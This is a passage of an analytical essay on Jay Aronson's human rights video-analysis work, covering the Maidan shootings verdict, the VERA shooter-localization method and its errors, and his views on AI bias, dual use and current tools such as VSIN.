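It might not have changed much. The published verdict replaces names with numbered codes. Judging by those codes, the court removed two of the three reconstructed deaths from the murder charges. In one, it saw signs that the killer had exceeded the limits of self-defense against a group that included an armed person, and it held that officers who had not taken part in that shooting could not be held responsible for it. In the other, it found no proof that the defendants were involved. Neither death is among the 28 cases, out of 128 deaths and injuries, in which the court considered police involvement unproven and could not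 rule out unknown shooters. Yatsenko may well have been right about where the shots came from, but the court wanted proof against individuals, and a line of fire traces shots only to a group of officers.

The court wanted more analysis of this kind. It complained that in many cases investigators had established where a victim stood, which way the body faced and where the wound was, but nobody had asked ballistics specialists to work out the sector of fire. The prosecution had more than a year to arrange this and did not. The judges also relied heavily on other video. They repeatedly used a multi-screen compilation of the morning to time events to the second, so aligned footage clearly mattered even though the Center's program did not.

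On October 18, 2023, the court sentenced the Berkut commander Oleh Yanishevskyi to life in prison. Two other officers, Pavlo Abroskin and one surnamed Zinchenko, received 15 years for murder, according to Euromaidan Press' *Decade-long Euromaidan massacre trial ends with life sentence for 1 officer* (2023). None of the three was in court; Ukraine had handed them to Russia in a 2019 prisoner exchange, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Court Sentences Ex-Police Officers Over 2014 Maidan Shootings*. Oleksandr Marynchenko received five years for abuse of power, which he had already served in pretrial detention, and the court acquitted Serhiy Tamtura. The prosecutor and a defense lawyer announced appeals, the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group (2023) reported.

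In the Kyiv Independent's *Euromaidan murders case*, the former investigator Gorbatuk says that photographs and video proved all the Berkut officers had coordinated their actions. The presiding judge saw evidence of coordination among the three convicted of murder, but none involving Marynchenko and Tamtura.

### Locating a shooter from sound

The Maidan work inspired a later system, Video Event Reconstruction and Analysis (VERA), which estimates a shooter's position from the sound of gunfire on smartphone video. Liang, then a doctoral student, built it with Hauptmann and Aronson, and they released the code in October 2019. *Technical Report of the Video Event Reconstruction and Analysis (VERA) System* (Liang, Aronson and Hauptmann, 2019) describes the method.

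VERA can estimate the shooter's distance from a single video if the bullet is faster than sound and travels toward the camera. The camera first records the sharp crack of the bullet's shock wave, then the muzzle blast, which travels from the gun at the speed of sound. The gap between the two sounds is longer when the gun is farther away.

For a camera close to the line of fire, the distance to the gun is roughly D = t × s × b / (b − s), where t is the time between the bullet's crack and the muzzle blast, s is the speed of sound and b is the speed of the bullet. If t is 0.6 seconds, sound travels at 340 meters per second and the bullet travels at 850, the gun is 340 meters away. The crack arrives 0.4 seconds after the shot and the blast arrives after 1 second.

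Users rarely know the exact speeds or angle, so they enter a range for each. VERA picks random values within those ranges, typically 10,000 times, and draws the resulting distances on a map as a ring around the camera.

Analysts can also estimate direction from two synchronized videos. If one camera records the muzzle blast half a second before the other, the shooter is 170 meters closer to the first camera. The shooter's possible positions then lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third camera adds two more pairs, each with its own curve, and the shooter should be near where the curves and rings overlap. Comparing arrival times requires only the blast, so it also works for slower bullets and explosions.

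For this, a person aligns the videos by sight, frame by frame, because lining them up on the gunshot would erase the delay that VERA uses. At 30 frames per second, the remaining error is up to 33 milliseconds, in which sound travels about 11 meters. The error in the shooter's position can be much larger, especially if the two cameras are close together.

The team tested VERA on the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, in which a gunman fired on a concert from the Mandalay Bay hotel. Estimates from three videos of the first minute overlapped at the hotel's north wing, where the gunman had been. In *Carnegie Mellon System Locates Shooters Using Smartphone Video* (Spice, 2019), Hauptmann said the team had not expected a phone to pick up anything as short as the crack.

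Spice's article, a university announcement, also says that VERA calculates camera positions and identifies the type of gun, but the technical report lists both as future work. Users placed the cameras on the map by hand, marked the crack and the blast on a graph of the sound, and supplied the bullet's speed.

The bullet's speed is a serious source of error. VERA assumes that it stays constant, although a bullet can lose half its speed over 700 meters. If the bullet in the example above averaged 680 meters per second instead of 850, the same gap would put the gun 408 meters away instead of 340. Liang, Aronson and Hauptmann (2019), in *Shooter Localization Using Social Media Videos*, call the assumption "bad" and advise users to enter a wide range of speeds, which makes the ring wider and the result less precise. They also found that the distance estimate depends heavily on timing the two noises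 correctly, while the curves depend on placing the cameras correctly.

Neither publication gives the Las Vegas error in meters. The researchers also knew the gunman's location before they started, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it would point to the wrong building.

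## What Aronson argues about AI in human rights investigations

Aronson set out most of his views on AI in 2018, in his two articles on the Center's video tools and in two chapters of *New Technologies for Human Rights Law and Practice*, which he edited with the legal scholar Molly Land. He thinks human rights groups need automated video analysis because governments and companies already have it, but that the software can do much less than its users may hope.

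### The case for counterforensics

By the summer of 2017, people had filmed an estimated one million videos of the Syrian conflict. Aronson writes in his chapter *The Utility of User-Generated Content in Human Rights Investigations* (2018) that watching them all would have taken longer than the war had lasted. Human Rights First's *How AI Could Help the Fight for Accountability and Justice* mentions activists in Nigeria and Belarus who have the same problem with large amounts of protest footage.

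Aronson cites three programs at the US intelligence community's research agency that were already developing software for this kind of work. He wants human rights groups to catch up through counterforensics, a term he takes from Eyal Weizman of the research group Forensic Architecture. It means examining the conduct of states and armed groups with investigative tools that the state nearly monopolizes.

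Aronson expects the main benefit to be context. A government can circulate a clip of protesters throwing Molotov cocktails and leave out the police attack on the same people the day before. That omission is easier to expose if anyone can search the footage by time and place. Video also makes it harder for officials to claim that an act never happened, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen called "literal denial", so they have to justify the act instead.

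Aronson also has a personal reason. An image of a dismembered child in a video from Syria traumatized him, and he writes that the Center did its research in large part to limit people's exposure to such images. Software can reduce the hours an investigator spends watching video, but someone who checks the results of a search for corpses will still see mostly corpses, so the benefit depends on what the investigator is looking for.

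### What the software cannot do

Aronson argues that video search software narrows down what a person has to examine but does not produce evidence. The analyst makes the factual claim that goes to court, and Aronson expects this to weaken some legal challenges. His account is fair for E-LAMP, which returned a ranked list of clips, but less true of VERA, which estimates where a shooter stood. A search also affects which evidence is found, because it can miss clips.

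Aronson insists that people check the software's results because those results are probabilities and because abuses have to be understood in context. A video may not show whether anyone made threats before the recording began. The way a person falls may suggest where a bullet came from, but it takes a ballistics expert to work out its path. Checking is slow. According to The Heights, a student newspaper, Aronson told a Boston College audience that the Euromaidan lawyers had gone through every audio match. The lawyers feared that any mistake "would discredit the entire evidence package".

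More footage does not remove bias or gaps, because the same things tend to go unfilmed. Victims may be unable to record, and perpetrators may seize the recordings. Even a filmed event can be impossible to confirm. Weizman calls this the "threshold of detectability". If a person in a photograph is about one pixel in size, the image holds a trace of them that nobody can verify. Viewers can also disagree about clear footage, as they did about the 1991 video of Los Angeles police beating Rodney King.

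Training data also introduce bias. In Aronson's simplest example, a program that learns grammar from many verbs ending in "-ing", and no other words with that ending, may classify "king" as a verb. Many face recognition systems were worse at identifying people of African descent, and he thought this was most likely because developers of Asian or European descent had left them out of the training data. He expected bad press and demand from corporate, military and intelligence customers to lead to a fix. He does not discuss the drawback that a system that misidentifies fewer Black protesters also correctly identifies more of them.

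Aronson doubted that investigators would use face recognition soon. Social media video was usually too low in resolution, beards and head coverings hid much of the face, and injury or decay could make a dead person unrecognizable even to relatives.

The last limit Aronson describes is cost, since the need for expertise and computing power favors large organizations in North America and Western Europe. These organizations can extract information from local groups and use it for their own priorities. Aronson and colleagues warn that if courts and campaigns come to expect elaborate reconstructions, only the best-financed groups may be able to produce them. They promised to release as much code as possible and to keep helping users, but admitted that most groups would be unable to use the tools without help for the foreseeable future. In 2019 the Center partnered with the University of Pretoria's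 Centre for Human Rights. Aronson said he wanted to engage directly with researchers and practitioners in the Global South (Simmons 2019, *CMU, University of Pretoria Create New Partnership For Human Rights Accountability*).

### Testimony without video

Aronson also worries that courts and the public may come to rely on video so much that they stop taking victims and witnesses seriously unless footage supports them. This is a prediction, since he cites no case in which it has happened, but one of his case studies shows how much it could matter.

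In 2015 Amnesty International accused the Nigerian military of executing more than 1,200 people. It drew on more than 400 interviews and 800 leaked official documents, as well as over 90 videos. One video shows soldiers and militiamen with 16 captives beside a mass grave, and five of the captives being killed. Witnesses said the other 11 died too, but a court that relied only on the video would count only those five. Amnesty also alleged that more than 7,000 people had died in military custody, many of them from hunger, thirst or disease in cells where few outsiders could film.

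Even good evidence may achieve little. Aronson writes that the spread of video had not yet made senior officials more accountable, because that takes political will. In their chapter *The Promise and Peril of Human Rights Technology* (2018), Land and Aronson warn that funders may favor collecting information because technology can help with it, and neglect the campaigning that creates political pressure. This is a serious objection to the Center's own program. Aronson's best answer is that preserved evidence can matter decades later. In 2016, a court convicted Chad's former dictator Hissène Habré of crimes from the 1980s.

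### Open code and dual use

Aronson wants developers to publish their code so that outside experts and people caught up in an investigation can test it, and so that groups with little money can use it. The early disputes over DNA testing support the case for outside testing. But he also says that much of the bias comes from training data, which outsiders could not see from the code alone, so they would need to test the trained model as well.

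AI tools for analyzing video can also endanger the people who appear in it. A government could scan protest footage for faces, search thousands of clips for a name, or find where a dissident was filming. Aronson thought many abusive governments were probably already using such technology. He argues that suppliers can restrict the materials and equipment that weapons require, but computer scientists can do little to control the spread of software. He concedes that open code makes this worse and that there are "no easy fixes".

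The Center's own work was useful for policing. The Center applied event reconstruction to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and the 2016 Dallas shootings, and in 2018 Carnegie Mellon University publicized the research as a way to help catch suspects in mass shootings. The same tools may also help trace protesters through a crowd's videos.

Aronson replies that human rights groups should have equal access to the technology. At Boston College he said colleagues had assured him that governments probably had it already, and that a government "is going to get what the government wants" because it has so much money. If so, withholding the code would hurt human rights groups but have little effect on governments.

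This argument is persuasive when applied to a rich country's intelligence agency, but less so for a provincial police force or a militia that could never build such a system but could download one. Aronson and colleagues themselves fear retaliation by "perpetrators and their allies", who could include people with far fewer resources than a government.

Equal access to the technology would also leave states with more power than human rights groups. Police who identify a protester can arrest her that evening, while a human rights group that identifies an officer can publish his name or ask a prosecutor to act. Aronson's account of political will suggests that the prosecutor often won't. States also hold passport and driver's license photographs, taken under the standardized conditions that suit face recognition best. Land and Aronson concede that "accessibility is not enough", because using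 technology well depends on expertise, maintenance and governance that are unequally distributed.

An organization's access also does not protect the people who film abuses or appear in the footage. Investigators can obscure faces, but Aronson and his co-authors expect hostile actors to defeat such safeguards eventually.

His chapter with Land also weakens Aronson's claim that computer scientists can do little. It argues that design makes abuse easier or harder, and that engineers can build a router that permits surveillance or one that doesn't. Developers cannot recall code once it is public, but they can choose what to build and release. For example, they could publish a program that aligns videos by sound, but give a face-matching tool only to groups they had vetted and let outside experts test it. Vetting would exclude some deserving groups and might fail. Still, Aronson's reply is a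 good argument for giving human rights groups these tools, but a weaker one for giving every tool to everyone.

### Public positions on AI

Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now prepared the Toronto Declaration. The Center took part in the meeting of about two dozen technologists and human rights practitioners that finalized the text, and it endorsed the declaration in May 2018. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation had endorsed it by its launch on May 16, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018).

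Most of the declaration concerns preventing harm. The text published by Amnesty International (2021) warns that opaque systems can contribute to discrimination or repression if adopted without safeguards. But it also calls on states and companies to promote machine learning that helps people exercise their rights, for example through better medical diagnosis. Aronson and his colleague Enrique Piracés singled out this part. In *CHRS Endorses the “Toronto Declaration” on Equality and Non-Discrimination in Machine Learning*, Piracés and Aronson (2018) write that human rights groups tended to see AI "through a dystopian lens". They accepted that the dangers were real and that laws could reduce some of them, but argued that good uses would come only if technologists and human rights practitioners built them together.

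The Center joined the Partnership on AI two years later, when the coalition had 100 partners in 13 countries. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CHRS Joins Partnership on AI* (2020), Aronson says the Center wants AI to serve humanity and not worsen existing social inequalities.

He has also taught a course called "Killer Robots? The Ethics, Law, and Politics of Drones and AI in War". Carnegie Mellon University's *Killer Robots* page gives an earlier title, "Drone Warfare and Killer Robots". His chapter with Land identifies one problem with automation, which is that it can hide who made a decision. Human rights groups often work by naming and shaming, so they need someone to name. The chapter gives the example of water meters in Soweto, South Africa, that cut off households automatically. Because a valve had shut off the water, people did not immediately see a human rights violation.

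None of the publications and statements described here discusses AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

### How his views compare with current practice

A project in Bangladesh shows how much the tools have changed. Activate Rights, a Bangladeshi digital rights collective, and the video organization WITNESS gathered more than 10,000 images and videos of the 2024 uprising against Sheikh Hasina's government. Investigators are analyzing them with VSIN, a platform that combines open-source models with commercial ones such as Google's Gemini. Eron, Edwards and Issacharoff, who describe the project in *Symposium on Visual Investigations*, are frank about mistakes but give no error rates, and Issacharoff created the platform.

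VSIN first groups duplicate videos. Investigators then set up a chain of questions for the model, such as whether a clip shows people in uniform and, if so, whether they used weapons. The platform indexes descriptions of each 30-second clip, so an investigator can type "train tracks" and go to the matching moments.

VSIN's users can start a search with a phrase, which overcomes what Aronson called the "cold start" problem, because E-LAMP needed example clips to learn any new object. Aronson's doubts about faces are also out of date. VSIN matches faces and voices across a collection, which can show that the same person appears repeatedly but doesn't establish who it is. Because VSIN does this with open-source models, a police force could use similar ones, which makes the dual-use problem Aronson described more pressing.

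AI has improved less clearly at finding locations. Gemini correctly located a picture of a bus stand from a partly visible sign. But it placed a video at a college because of a sign that only marked the road to it, and it confused a police traffic zone with the neighborhood of the same name. Aronson predicted in 2018 that such systems would improve but probably never replace human knowledge, and so far he has been right.

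Aronson's case for human checking has become stronger, but his distinction between narrowing a search and producing evidence has become harder to maintain, because Gemini describes what happens in a clip, whereas E-LAMP pointed to it. Eron and colleagues warn that a model told to document threats to public order might write "rioter" where it would otherwise write "protester". An investigator who reads the description first may see the footage in those terms, which makes the human check less independent. Eron and colleagues ask whether software should hide descriptions until the investigator wants them, which seems a sensible precaution.

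Commercial models have eased the problem of access that Aronson describes, because a group no longer needs its own computer scientists to search a large archive. But they have worsened the problem of scrutiny he also describes, since the group depends on a company whose model outsiders cannot fully inspect. It is not yet clear how investigators should document such a model's output for a court.

Aronson also warned that fakes could discredit real footage, and synthetic video strengthens that warning. His 2018 example was Russia's response to the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. The Russian defense ministry released satellite images to blame Ukraine, but the investigative group Bellingcat concluded from vegetation and other details that the images were misdated and altered. Today anyone can generate a realistic video from a written description, and Eron and colleagues list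 AI detection among the standard methods of verification.

An official can also dismiss a real video as AI-generated, so footage is a weaker defense against literal denial than it was when Aronson wrote. Comparing many independent recordings, as the Center did in Kyiv, is still a good response, but it doesn't help when only one person filmed the event, which Aronson and colleagues say happens often.
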